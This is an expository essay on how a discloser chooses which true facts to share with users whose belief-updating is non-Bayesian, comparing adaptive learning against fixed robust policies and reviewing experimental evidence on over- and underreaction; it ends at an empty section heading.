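# Choosing which facts to share: learning how a user updates beliefs, or committing to a fixed robust policy

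## The problem: sharing facts without knowing how they will be taken

Selective disclosure is the practice of choosing which true facts to pass on to someone who will act on them. A doctor does it when she decides which test results to bring up with a patient. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the example of an online marketplace that sends merchants fraud warnings about incoming orders. In both cases there is more to tell than the other person has time for, so someone has to choose, and the choice affects what the other person does.

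The discloser is the person or system that chooses which facts to share. The user is the person who receives those facts, updates their beliefs and acts. This choice is hard because users take the same fact differently. For example, one merchant treats a fraud warning as strong evidence and asks for more verification, while another barely changes her beliefs and ships the order. A marketplace could choose its warnings to suit each merchant if it knew which kind it was dealing with, but it usually doesn't know.

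A discloser who doesn't know how a user updates beliefs has two broad options. The discloser can infer this from the user's responses and adapt, or commit in advance to a disclosure policy that works tolerably well for every plausible type of user.

### Beliefs, evidence and the decision to act

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule is the correct way to compute a posterior. It is simplest in odds (a probability of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3). The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

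*Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bag that holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. You draw one, flip it once, and see heads. The chance that you hold the fair coin has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.36. Someone then offers you a $1 bet that pays $1.40 if the same coin lands heads again. The chance of heads is about 0.76, so you would gain 6 cents on average and the bet is worth taking. A person who doesn't mind risk but turns it down must still think the two coins nearly equally likely, which means they updated less than you did on the same flip.

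An updating rule is a function that maps a person's prior belief and the evidence to their new belief. Bayes' rule is one example. If a user follows a different rule, their new belief after each piece of evidence can differ from the Bayesian posterior, which is the true probability given that evidence.

Disclosers often see only what the user does, which depends on an action cutoff, the belief at which the user switches from one action to another. Chen and colleagues derive this cutoff from the stakes. Suppose acting gains the user *a* if the claim is true and loses them *b* if it is false, while doing nothing yields zero. At belief *p*, acting is worth *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). The cutoff doesn't depend on how the user updates beliefs, so two users with the same prior and the same stakes have the same cutoff but can still act differently on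 the same fact if they update differently.

### Two updating rules

The linear rule puts the new belief somewhere on the line between the prior and the Bayesian posterior:

new belief = (1 − alpha) × prior + alpha × Bayesian posterior

Alpha is the weight the user gives to evidence. At 1 the user updates as a Bayesian would, and at 0 their beliefs never change. (Chen and colleagues write the rule with *w*, which is 1 minus alpha.) The person who refuses the coin bet has an alpha of at most a quarter.

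The other rule goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, who ran experiments on whether people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of new belief = c × prior log-odds + beta × log-likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where c and beta both equal 1. A user with c below 1 gives too little weight to the prior, which is called base-rate neglect. A user with beta below 1 underreacts to the evidence, and a user with beta above 1 overreacts. Many papers write c as alpha, but that alpha is unrelated to the evidence weight in the linear rule.

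Under both rules, a user with a given prior forms a new belief that depends on the evidence only through the Bayesian posterior. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) call this property systematic distortion in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, and it makes the discloser's problem manageable. For example, two different tests that both lead to a Bayesian posterior of 0.75 will leave such a user with the same belief. Someone who reads one finding in two newspapers and counts it twice has no such fixed distortion, because their belief depends on how the evidence arrived.

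*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that the linear and Grether rules differ when evidence is conclusive or worthless. Suppose a user has a prior of 0.25 and sees evidence that proves the claim. A linear user with an alpha of 0.55 moves only to about 0.66, while a Grether user with any beta above zero moves to 1. If the evidence is worthless, the linear user stays at 0.25, but a Grether user with a c of 0.5 still moves up to about 0.37. Laboratory experiments document both underreaction and base-rate neglect, so a discloser has to consider both rules.

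### An example with two checks

A user is considering a claim with a prior of 0.25. It might be the claim that an order is fraudulent, with the action being to hold the order. Acting gains the user 0.40 if the claim is true and costs 0.60 if it is false, so acting at true probability *p* is worth *p* − 0.60 and the action cutoff is 0.60. Without further evidence the user does nothing and gets zero. (Pan and colleagues use the same prior and cutoff in one of their illustrations.)

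Two checks bear on the claim, and the discloser can report only one of them.

- Check A always comes up positive when the claim is true, and comes up positive in 1/9 of cases when it is false. It is positive 1/3 of the time, and a positive puts the Bayesian posterior at 0.75.
- Check B comes up positive in 40% of true cases and never in false ones. It is positive 1/10 of the time, and a positive puts the Bayesian posterior at 1.

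A negative result on either check lowers the probability of the claim, and the user still does nothing, so all the value comes from positive results. Here is what each check is worth to two users who follow the linear rule.

| User | Belief after positive A | Average gain from A | Belief after positive B | Average gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha 0.8 | 0.65, acts | 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.85, acts | 1/10 × 0.40 = 0.04 |
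| alpha 0.55 | 0.525, does not act | 0 | 0.6625, acts | 1/10 × 0.40 = 0.04 |

Check A catches every true case but raises some false alarms. For a user who responds to it, A is slightly better than B, which has no false alarms but misses six true cases in ten. A linear user's belief reaches 0.60 only if the evidence raises the true probability to 0.25 + 0.35/alpha, which is about 0.69 for the first user and 0.89 for the second, whose alpha is 0.55. A positive result from A raises it only to 0.75, so the second user doesn't respond. A moves anyone with alpha of at least 0.7, while B moves anyone with alpha of at least about 0.47, below which a user won't act even on proof.

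A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy available to someone who knew the user's rule. Reporting B to the user with alpha 0.8 has a regret of 0.01. Reporting A to the user with alpha 0.55 has a regret of 0.04.

If users follow Grether's rule with c = 1, a positive A convinces anyone with a beta above roughly 0.68, and a positive B convinces anyone who reacts to evidence at all. A user who updates very little can therefore be convinced under Grether's rule but not under the other rule, and the discloser may know neither which rule the user follows nor the value of its parameter.

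What a reported result implies depends on how the discloser chose to report it. Here, the discloser picks the check before seeing either result, then reports the result whatever it is. This is a disclosure policy, meaning a rule for which facts to show in which circumstances, set before the discloser learns the facts. Suppose instead the discloser looked at both results and reported B when it was positive and A otherwise. Then the user would hear of a positive A only when B had come up negative, and the true probability after that report would be 0.64 instead of 0.75, even though the report itself would be just as accurate.

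The table also scores each outcome by the true probability, not the user's belief. After a positive A, the user with alpha 0.8 thinks acting is worth 0.05, when it is worth 0.15. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that it is unclear how to define the value of information for a non-Bayesian, since the user's own estimate and the true one differ. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) treats the "paternalistic" valuation, which uses true probabilities, as a natural choice. This valuation seems right for a discloser who cares how things turn out for the user, though it assumes that the discloser has the probabilities right.

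Always giving the more informative report doesn't solve the problem. One source is more informative than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if you could reproduce the weaker source by adding noise to the stronger. A Bayesian user then does at least as well with the stronger source in every decision. But neither A nor B is more informative in this sense, because only A can rule the claim out and only B can prove it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) also shows that the guarantee can fail for users who aren't Bayesian, because better data can push them towards beliefs at which they choose badly. For example, a third check might always be positive when the claim is true and positive in a third of false cases. After a positive, the true probability is 0.5, and a Bayesian wouldn't act. A Grether user with c of 1 and beta of 2 would put it at 0.75, act,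 and lose 0.10 on average each time, so they would do better with no report.

Finally, the discloser reports once per claim. Repetition would matter because a user who underreacts can move further each time they hear the same news, an effect that *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses. A linear user with alpha 0.4 reaches 0.55 after a positive B. If they hear it again and treat it as fresh evidence, they reach 0.73, well over the cutoff.

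### Serving the user or persuading them

Disclosers can have different goals. A serving discloser scores a policy by what it does for the user. One example is the doctor described by De Clippel and Zhang, who wants what is best for the patient but knows that the patient updates too little on bad news. The doctor must decide which tests to run so that the patient agrees to surgery when it is necessary. A persuading discloser wants a particular action whether or not it is good for the user, such as the prosecutor they also describe, who wants as many convictions as possible, just or not, and faces a judge prone to base-rate neglect.

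The prosecutor example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), from which much of this literature descends. The judge is Bayesian, starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the outcome honestly. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. A report of guilt then raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

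That scheme depends heavily on the judge's updating rule. If her alpha is 0.8, the same report raises her belief in guilt only to 0.46, so she acquits everyone. A prosecutor who knew her alpha could raise the true probability of guilt to 0.55 by allowing fewer false accusations, and still get convictions about 55% of the time. A discloser who aims to persuade looks for the weakest evidence that will succeed, which leaves no margin for error about the user.

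In the two-check example, a persuading discloser, who wants the user to act as often as possible, and a serving discloser happen to agree. Both prefer A for the user with alpha 0.8 and B for the user with alpha 0.55. Their preferences differ once they have more checks to choose from. With a Bayesian user, the persuading discloser would prefer a version of A with a false-positive rate of 2/9. It leaves the posterior at exactly 0.60, and the user acts 42% of the time, with an average gain of zero. The serving discloser would prefer full disclosure, which reveals whether the claim is true. The user then acts only 25% of the time but gains 0.10 on average.

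Models differ a lot in how freely the sender can choose what to share. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the prosecutor choose any investigation. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), an algorithm can only highlight some of the true features of a case, which is closer to the usual position of someone who has a set of facts and limited room to present them. The two parties' interests can also align only partly. The marketplace and its merchants both dislike fraud, but the marketplace cares about buyers' trust across the whole site, and the merchant has to pay for the verification.

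### The two candidate policies

A fixed robust policy is a disclosure policy that the discloser chooses once, to perform acceptably under every updating rule in the plausible set, meaning the rules the discloser is not willing to rule out. The set can be as small as the two alphas in the table, or much broader. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022) assumes only that the user behaves nearly like a Bayesian, without committing to a particular rule. One possible standard for "acceptably" is the policy's worst-case value, which is its value under the least favourable rule in the set.

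An adaptive policy changes as the user's responses reveal how they update. It requires the same user to face a series of similar claims and keep roughly the same updating rule throughout. In Pan and colleagues' model, the discloser faces a new case each round, commits to a way of disclosing, and then sees only which action the user took. Some of these disclosures may be probes, which the discloser chooses at least partly to learn from the user's response.

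A discloser who knows that alpha is either 0.8 or 0.55 could report check A and wait for a positive. If the user acts on it, alpha is 0.8. If not, alpha is 0.55 and the discloser can switch to check B. Reporting A has a regret of 0.04 a round if alpha is 0.55, and only one round in three brings a positive. Starting with B has a regret of at most 0.01 a round, but the user would act on a positive B at either value of alpha, so the discloser would never learn which value is correct.

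## How people actually update, and whether their rule stays the same

A discloser rarely has reason to think that alpha must be either 0.8 or 0.55. Fixed and adaptive policies both start from a longer list of plausible updating rules, and most of the evidence for choosing those rules comes from laboratory experiments.

In the standard experiment, participants see two bags and know the proportions of red and blue balls in each, which differ. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws a ball and shows it to them, and they say how likely the ball is to have come from each bag. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, so the experimenter can measure how far participants depart from it. Researchers can then estimate c and beta by fitting Grether's rule to the stated beliefs with a regression.

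These experiments mostly find underreaction. Benjamin's 2019 handbook review is the standard summary, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) use it as their baseline in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They count 500 blocks of experimental data from 21 papers on the simplest version of the task, and cite Benjamin's conclusion that underreaction is "by far the dominant direction of bias". Benjamin also found that underreaction increases as the evidence gets stronger. But whenever participants in the 21 papers saw a single ball, the more common colour made up at least 60% of the bag, so the experiments had hardly tested weak evidence.

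### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues ran the missing test. In each of 12 rounds of their first experiment, 500 online participants saw a card from one of two decks and gave the probability that it came from each. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, in proportions that made the exact answer hard to work out. The correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from barely above 0.5 to 0.95, depending on the decks.

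Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but on average they moved too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. The crossover came at a correct belief of about 0.64. The curve that the researchers fitted to the answers is

perceived log-likelihood ratio = 0.88 × (true log-likelihood ratio)^0.76

Here is what that curve implies for beta and alpha when the prior is 0.5.

| Correct belief after the card | Belief on the fitted curve | Implied beta | Implied alpha |
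|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.538 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.609 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.720 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Neither parameter is constant. From 0.75 upwards, a linear rule with an alpha of about 0.85 describes the average answer quite well, while beta keeps falling. For weak evidence, the linear rule needs an alpha above 1. On the weakest cards, participants answered as if the evidence were more than twice as strong as it was.

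Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing people know which way a fact points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. People therefore move their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value, which is too high for weak facts and too low for strong ones. The explanation assumes that people pay attention to the fact and that its direction is clear, and both assumptions matter to a discloser. Some facts may be so weak that nobody notices them, and when the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay close to their prior.

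A second experiment, with 500 participants and 15 rounds, varied the prior between 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The pattern held, with a crossover at 0.68. Base-rate neglect was mild. When the researchers allowed for it in the fitted curve, the weight on the prior was 0.94.

The small difference between the two experiments would matter in the example with two checks. A positive on check A has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a Grether user with c of 1 needs a beta of about 0.68 to act on it. If we apply the experiments' curves to evidence of that strength, the first gives a beta of 0.73 and the second gives 0.65. The average participant would therefore hold the order on one estimate and ship it on the other, so a discloser can't use the average to predict what a user will do in a case this close.

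Card-deck experiments are artificial, and participants may treat them as maths problems. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and compared their answers with estimates from a calculator that uses historical game data. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and stock option markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off, and less excessively or too little close to the end. Market prices don't reveal any one person's rule, but they make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of low-stakes experiments.

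### Complexity, surprise and presentation

People can also overreact to stronger evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, used the bag experiment but varied the number of bags from 2 to 11. People generally underreacted with two equally likely bags, but with three, a majority overreacted at every signal strength tested. Both the share of people overreacting and the size of the overreaction grew with the number of bags.

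Their explanation is about attention. Suppose an asset could be one of five types, equally likely, with a 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70% chance of rising in price. If the price rises, the belief that the asset is the best type should go from 0.20 to only 0.28, because the middling types often rise in price too. But a price rise brings the best type to mind, and people give it too much weight. With only two types, this mistake is smaller, and general imprecision in handling the numbers tends to make people underreact instead.

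The number of possibilities doesn't produce overreaction by itself. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) removed the cues that draw attention to particular possibilities. Participants then underreacted in both simple and complex settings, and more in the complex ones. A user who is told that a symptom fits one disease out of ten might therefore overreact or underreact, depending on whether the symptom brings that disease to mind.

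Surprise also affects how people update. When one bag was more likely from the start, participants in the 2024 experiments overreacted to evidence against the favourite and underreacted to evidence for it. Base-rate neglect would produce much the same pattern. For example, a Grether user with a c of 0.5 on the prior and a beta of 1 on the evidence, starting at 0.25, moves to 0.84 after a positive on check A, when they should move to 0.75. The linear rule would need an alpha of about 1.18 to match this. If the same user starts at 0.8 and sees a mildly supportive fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they drop to 0.75 when they should rise to 0.86. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that supportive evidence can weaken a belief in this way. The linear rule can't describe that response with any positive alpha.

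Presentation can move beliefs even when it carries no information. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had participants repeatedly report their beliefs during a laboratory task framed by a story. Irrelevant details in the story systematically shifted those beliefs. This complicates theory that relies on systematic distortion, because two accounts of the same test result, one bare and one with colourful details, lead to the same Bayesian posterior. If users respond to the two accounts differently, the discloser is choosing how to present a fact as well as which fact to share.

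Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the kind of question. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) contrasts the bag experiments with surveys of economic and financial forecasts, where people mostly overreact, especially at long horizons and for series whose movements soon fade. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) proposes a common explanation, which is that people start from a strength of evidence that their experience suggests is normal, then adjust too little for whichever features of the problem they overlook. Overlooking one feature gives the familiar pattern of overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence. Overlooking several can lead to overreaction to both, so a discloser can't assume that people won't overreact to strong evidence.

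### Is the rule a stable trait?

Learning a user's rule is useful only if they update the same way next time. There is some evidence that people have a general tendency to react strongly or weakly to feedback. In *Responsiveness to Feedback as a Personal Trait*, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave people repeated feedback on how they had done relative to others in a series of cognitive tests. On average people updated too little, and those who were especially unresponsive on one test tended to be unresponsive on others. Good and bad news had similar effects on average, even though people presumably wanted to have done well.

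The correlation across similar tests is encouraging for an adaptive policy, but it is a much weaker finding than a constant alpha. A discloser could rank users by responsiveness with some success, but couldn't assume that an estimate from one task predicts what a user will believe in another.

In Augenblick and colleagues' data, a person's own responses vary a lot. The regressions give each participant a separate intercept, which absorbs any general tendency to over- or underreact. The weight on the evidence still falls clearly as the evidence gets stronger, so a mix of people who always overreact and people who never do doesn't explain the pattern in the table. In all three experiments, participant, round and signal strength together explain only 16% to 24% of the variation in the weights.

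Some of the remaining variation comes from how the researchers calculate the weights. If a card should raise someone's belief to 51.25%, an answer of 52% gives a weight of 1.6 and an answer of 51% gives 0.8. That difference isn't evidence that the person's way of updating has changed. But a discloser who tries to learn from responses to weak facts will face the same problem, and will usually see only an action instead of a stated probability.

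Practice also changes the rule. In the first card experiment, the estimates imply that an extra unit of log-likelihood ratio reduced the weight on evidence by about 0.53 in the first round but only 0.07 in the last. In the second experiment, this reduction also shrank, from about 1.22 to 0.70. Participants did the same task for a few minutes, so a merchant who sees fraud warnings every day for a year could plausibly change more, though the card experiments don't show how much.

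Circumstances can also change how much people update. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) separately manipulated how much participants overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs and how costly information was. Participants updated less when they were more overconfident in this sense, and when information was more costly. Someone who is sure of their opinions on diet but unsure about pensions might therefore look stubborn about diet and open-minded about pensions. The same merchant might also respond less to a warning on a busy day, when there is less time to read it carefully.

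So the evidence supports the view that part of a person's updating rule is stable, but probably not that a fixed number can describe it. Researchers have also tended to study one bias at a time, which Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) says has made it hard to attribute a person's updating to any particular bias. Conclusions about individuals are therefore less certain than the averages suggest.

### When the source is an algorithm

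A user may weigh the same fact differently depending on who reports it. Pan and colleagues motivate their model partly with algorithm aversion, the tendency to give too little weight to advice from algorithms. People may stay anchored on their own judgement or find the algorithm's explanation only partly credible. Either would appear as an alpha below 1 in the linear rule.

However, a person can discount a source without being biased. Suppose a merchant is perfectly Bayesian but thinks that check A gives a positive in 1/3 of false cases, when the correct figure is 1/9. A positive would take her from 0.25 to 0.50. The discloser, who believes the correct figure, would expect 0.75 and conclude that her alpha is 0.5, when in fact she updates fully but underrates the check. She might respond fully to the same warning from a colleague, or start responding to the system once she has seen it get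 a few cases right. An alpha estimated from her responses to one source therefore reflects her opinion of that source as much as her general way of updating.

### Drawing up the plausible set

A discloser could respond to all this by declaring every rule plausible, but then almost any disclosure would look dangerous under some rule. It makes more sense to start with the rules that have evidence behind them and vary the range with the kind of fact. For a claim that is simply true or false, a reasonable starting set would contain:

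- Bayes' rule itself, since some users will be close to it.
- The linear rule with alpha between roughly 0.5 and 1 for strong facts. The average in the card experiments is about 0.85, and the lower values allow for differences between people and for distrust of the source.
- Grether's rule with beta between roughly 0.5 and 1 for strong facts, rising to 2 or a little more for very weak ones.
- Values of c below 1. The card experiments suggest something close to 1 on average, but a smaller c has such different effects that it is worth keeping in the set.
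- A rule like the fitted curve above, in which the weight on evidence falls as the evidence gets stronger.

These ranges are a judgement and apply only to average conditions. If the user is choosing between three or more possibilities, or the news is surprising, the set should also include overreaction to strong facts. If the user may distrust the source of the facts, the lower end should go down.

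The lower end doesn't need to reach zero, though. In the two-check example, a linear user with alpha below about 0.47 won't act even on proof. Every policy does equally badly with that user, so including them can't affect which policy has the lowest regret.

The upper end matters more than it might seem from the theory. Pan and colleagues allow alpha only up to 1, which rules out overreaction. They probably chose this limit partly because the linear rule can give a probability greater than 1 when alpha is above 1. For example, a user with a prior of 0.25 and an alpha of 1.2 would respond to proof with a belief of 1.15. The discloser can cap the belief at 1 or use Grether's rule, which never gives a probability above 1.

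The third check can harm users who overreact. A positive brings the true probability only to 0.50, and acting on it loses 0.10 on average. A linear user acts if alpha is at least 1.4, and a Grether user with a beta of 1, who weighs the evidence correctly, acts if c is below about 0.63. A discloser who considered only underreaction would think the check useless but harmless, because no user in the set would act on it.

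*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) brings many updating rules into one model, in which a person adopts the belief closest to their prior among those consistent with the news. Different definitions of "closest" produce Bayes' rule, under- and overreaction, confirmation bias and, with an extension, Grether's rule. The paper also finds that, for a discloser who wants to persuade, how the user distorts the prior makes no qualitative difference to the best policy, but how they distort the evidence does. The discloser fully reveals very different states when the distortion of evidence is concave (beta below 1 in Grether's rule) than when it is convex (beta above 1). If a discloser has limited time to narrow the set of rules a user might follow, this is a reason to work on beta before c, the distortion of the prior, though c still affects exactly how much evidence the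 user needs.

Suppose, finally, that a discloser has watched a user respond to several strong facts from even priors and correctly concluded that alpha is 0.85. The next fact is weak and raises the true probability from 0.50 to 0.55. The user acts if their belief reaches 0.56, so at a true probability of 0.55 they would do better not to act. The discloser predicts a belief of about 0.54 and sees no risk in sharing the fact. But if the user follows the curve from the card experiments, their belief will rise to about 0.565 and they will act. Their alpha for this fact is 1.29, even though their responses to the strong facts were all consistent with 0.85.

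## What a user's responses can and cannot reveal

Even if a user's updating rule never changes, their responses may not reveal it. A user's actions depend on their prior, their updating rule and their action cutoff, and the discloser usually sees none of these directly. Different combinations of the three can produce the same action after every possible fact. The true combination is then unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't single it out.

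### Three users who act alike

Suppose a marketplace sends fraud warnings to three merchants who all follow Grether's rule with c equal to 1. A merchant holds an order when her new odds of fraud reach the odds at her cutoff, which happens when

(likelihood ratio)^beta ≥ cutoff odds / prior odds

| Merchant | Prior | Cutoff | Beta | Likelihood ratio needed | Belief after a warning with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
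| Sluggish | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 0.513 |
| Cautious Bayesian | 0.25 | 0.871 | 1 | 20.25 | 0.769 |
| Sceptical Bayesian | 0.069 | 0.60 | 1 | 20.25 | 0.426 |

The sluggish merchant's odds have to rise from 1/3 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. With a beta of 0.5, she in effect takes the square root of every likelihood ratio, so she needs evidence with a ratio of 4.5 squared, or 20.25. The cautious merchant updates correctly, but holding a genuine order costs her so much that she wants to be 87% sure of fraud before she holds any order. The sceptical merchant also updates correctly and has the same stakes as the sluggish one, but she thinks fraud is rare.

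None of the three users responds to a positive on check A from the earlier example, which has a ratio of 9, and all of them respond to a positive on check B, which is proof. Even if the marketplace sent warnings of every strength for years, their records would be identical. A linear user with a prior of 0.25, a cutoff of 0.60 and an alpha of about 0.56 would also produce the same record.

The merchants differ in whether they are making a mistake. A warning with a ratio of 10 moves none of them to act, though it should raise a prior of 0.25 to 0.769. That is above the sluggish merchant's cutoff, so she is making a mistake by her own standard and loses 0.169 on average by shipping the order. The cautious merchant does update to 0.769, but her cutoff is higher, so she would lose 0.102 by holding the order.

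The marketplace might want to press a merchant who ignores such a warning, for example by repeating it until she holds the order. Pressing would help the sluggish merchant but override the cautious one's sound judgement. Whether it helps the sceptical merchant depends on whose prior is right. If a quarter of such orders are fraudulent, she gains 0.169 from holding this one. If she knows her customers better than the marketplace does and her prior of 0.069 is correct, she loses 0.174.

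### Why more choices don't settle it

Telling the cautious merchant from the sceptical one is an old problem in decision theory. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money much more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has a 10% chance.

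The general argument takes one line. A person's expected utility from an option is the sum, over possible states of the world, of

probability of the state × utility of what the option yields in that state

We can replace a user's probabilities with any others that are above zero in every state without changing how she ranks her options, as long as we multiply her utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. Each option's expected utility then stays the same. So even if we observe all her choices, we can't infer her beliefs from them unless we assume that her utility for an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective expected utility theory, conceded in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

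The cautious and sceptical merchants illustrate this rescaling. The cautious merchant's prior odds are 4.5 times the sceptical one's, and so is the ratio of her loss from a wrong hold to her gain from a right one. New evidence doesn't make their choices differ, because Bayes' rule multiplies both merchants' odds by the same number.

A user's utilities can also hide their updating rule. Chen and colleagues designed a test for whether a linear user's alpha is above or below a chosen level, but it requires the discloser to know the user's utilities and prior, even if that prior is wrong. They conjecture that no test can work if both are private, because different types of user might consistently take opposite actions and so reveal nothing about their bias.

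For the linear rule, a short calculation supports the conjecture. A linear user's expected utility from an action is alpha times its expected utility at the Bayesian posterior, plus (1 − alpha) times its expected utility at the prior. Now imagine a Bayesian whose payoff from each action in each state is

alpha × the linear user's payoff + (1 − alpha) × that action's average payoff at the prior

This Bayesian ranks the actions exactly as the linear user does after any evidence. For instance, the user from the two-check example with an alpha of 0.55 gains 0.40 or loses 0.60 by acting, and acting on the prior alone would be worth −0.35 to them. They behave just like a Bayesian who gains 0.0625 or loses 0.4875, and whose cutoff is therefore 0.89. The equivalence holds for any number of actions and states, so giving the user more options doesn't help distinguish the two. It holds even when the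 discloser knows the prior, provided the prior stays the same and the utilities could be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because one can define a planner that fits the behaviour in those situations too.

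It would be natural to reply that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that isn't enough. Three explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

An explanation that we would find reasonable, with ordinary wants and a list of specific biases, is more complicated than these. Reversing both the wants and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same complexity as the reasonable one. (The argument is partly informal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations, and a rigged language could make any of them the simplest.)

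Someone who tries to serve a person with a wholly unknown reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as that of the worst possible choice. For example, if a stranger loves one of two meals and hates the other, someone who doesn't know which is which could choose by coin flip. This loses, on average, half the difference in value between the meals, and no other method has a better worst case.

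This theorem allows planners that no discloser would take seriously. A discloser who starts from a plausible set like the one in the previous section, and assumes that merchants dislike being defrauded, makes what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Those assumptions rule out a merchant who secretly wants fraud and is bad at finding it, but they don't distinguish between the three merchants in the table, whose priors, stakes and updating rules are all quite ordinary. That narrower ambiguity seems more important in practice.

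Users' responses reveal less when the discloser doesn't know what information users have. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) studies people who share common beliefs and make choices over time. Any beliefs that explain a finite set of their choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so the paper concludes that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable". A discloser knows which facts it shared, which helps, but not what else the user has read or heard.

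Pooling data across users doesn't solve this either. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, study what we can infer about updating from the distribution of beliefs in a population when we can't observe people's information. In their model, a person who underreacts stays at the prior more often than a Bayesian would. They show that the data restrict only the average bias. A population in which half the people are Bayesian and half ignore all evidence looks the same as one in which everybody ignores half of it. The data may give only a range for the average. A marketplace with survey data on merchants' beliefs could therefore conclude that merchants underreact on average without learning which of them do, or by how much.

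### One threshold predicts behaviour

None of this prevents a discloser from predicting what a user will do. Pan and colleagues consider a discloser who knows neither the prior nor alpha, and who wants a linear user to act. The claim is either true or false and the user either acts or doesn't. The discloser always sends a warning when the claim is true, and sends one with probability *m* when it is false. The user acts on a warning if *m* is no higher than

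m* = prior × (alpha + (1 − alpha) × prior − cutoff) / ((1 − prior) × (cutoff − (1 − alpha) × prior))

The prior, alpha and the cutoff affect behaviour only through this one number. A warning with false-alarm rate *m* has a likelihood ratio of 1/*m*, so m* is 1/20.25, or about 5%, for each of the three merchants. The discloser can search for m* by varying the false-alarm rate and watching when the user stops responding. Pan and colleagues list the cutoff as an input to their search procedure, but no step uses it, so the procedure would work even if all three quantities were unknown.

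The reduction depends on having a single boundary between two actions. With more states and actions, there are several boundaries, and each can shift with alpha and every part of the prior. Pan and colleagues leave open how well a discloser can do in that case.

In the simple case, a persuading discloser needs to learn only m*, but a serving discloser needs to learn more. Suppose the marketplace can improve check A so that it still catches every fraudulent order but raises a false alarm on only 4/81 of genuine ones. Its likelihood ratio is then exactly 20.25, and all three merchants act on it. The marketplace must choose between this check and check B, which never raises a false alarm but misses 60% of fraud.

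If a quarter of orders are fraudulent, a merchant would hold 29% of orders with the improved check and 10% with B, so a persuading discloser picks the improved check for everyone. The improved check is also better for the sluggish merchant, who gains 0.078 per order from it and 0.040 from B. But the cautious merchant gains 0.013 per order from B and nothing from the improved check, because its false alarms cost her as much as she saves on fraud. The two merchants therefore need different checks, and the marketplace can never tell from their responses to warnings which merchant it is dealing with.

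### Bets with known stakes

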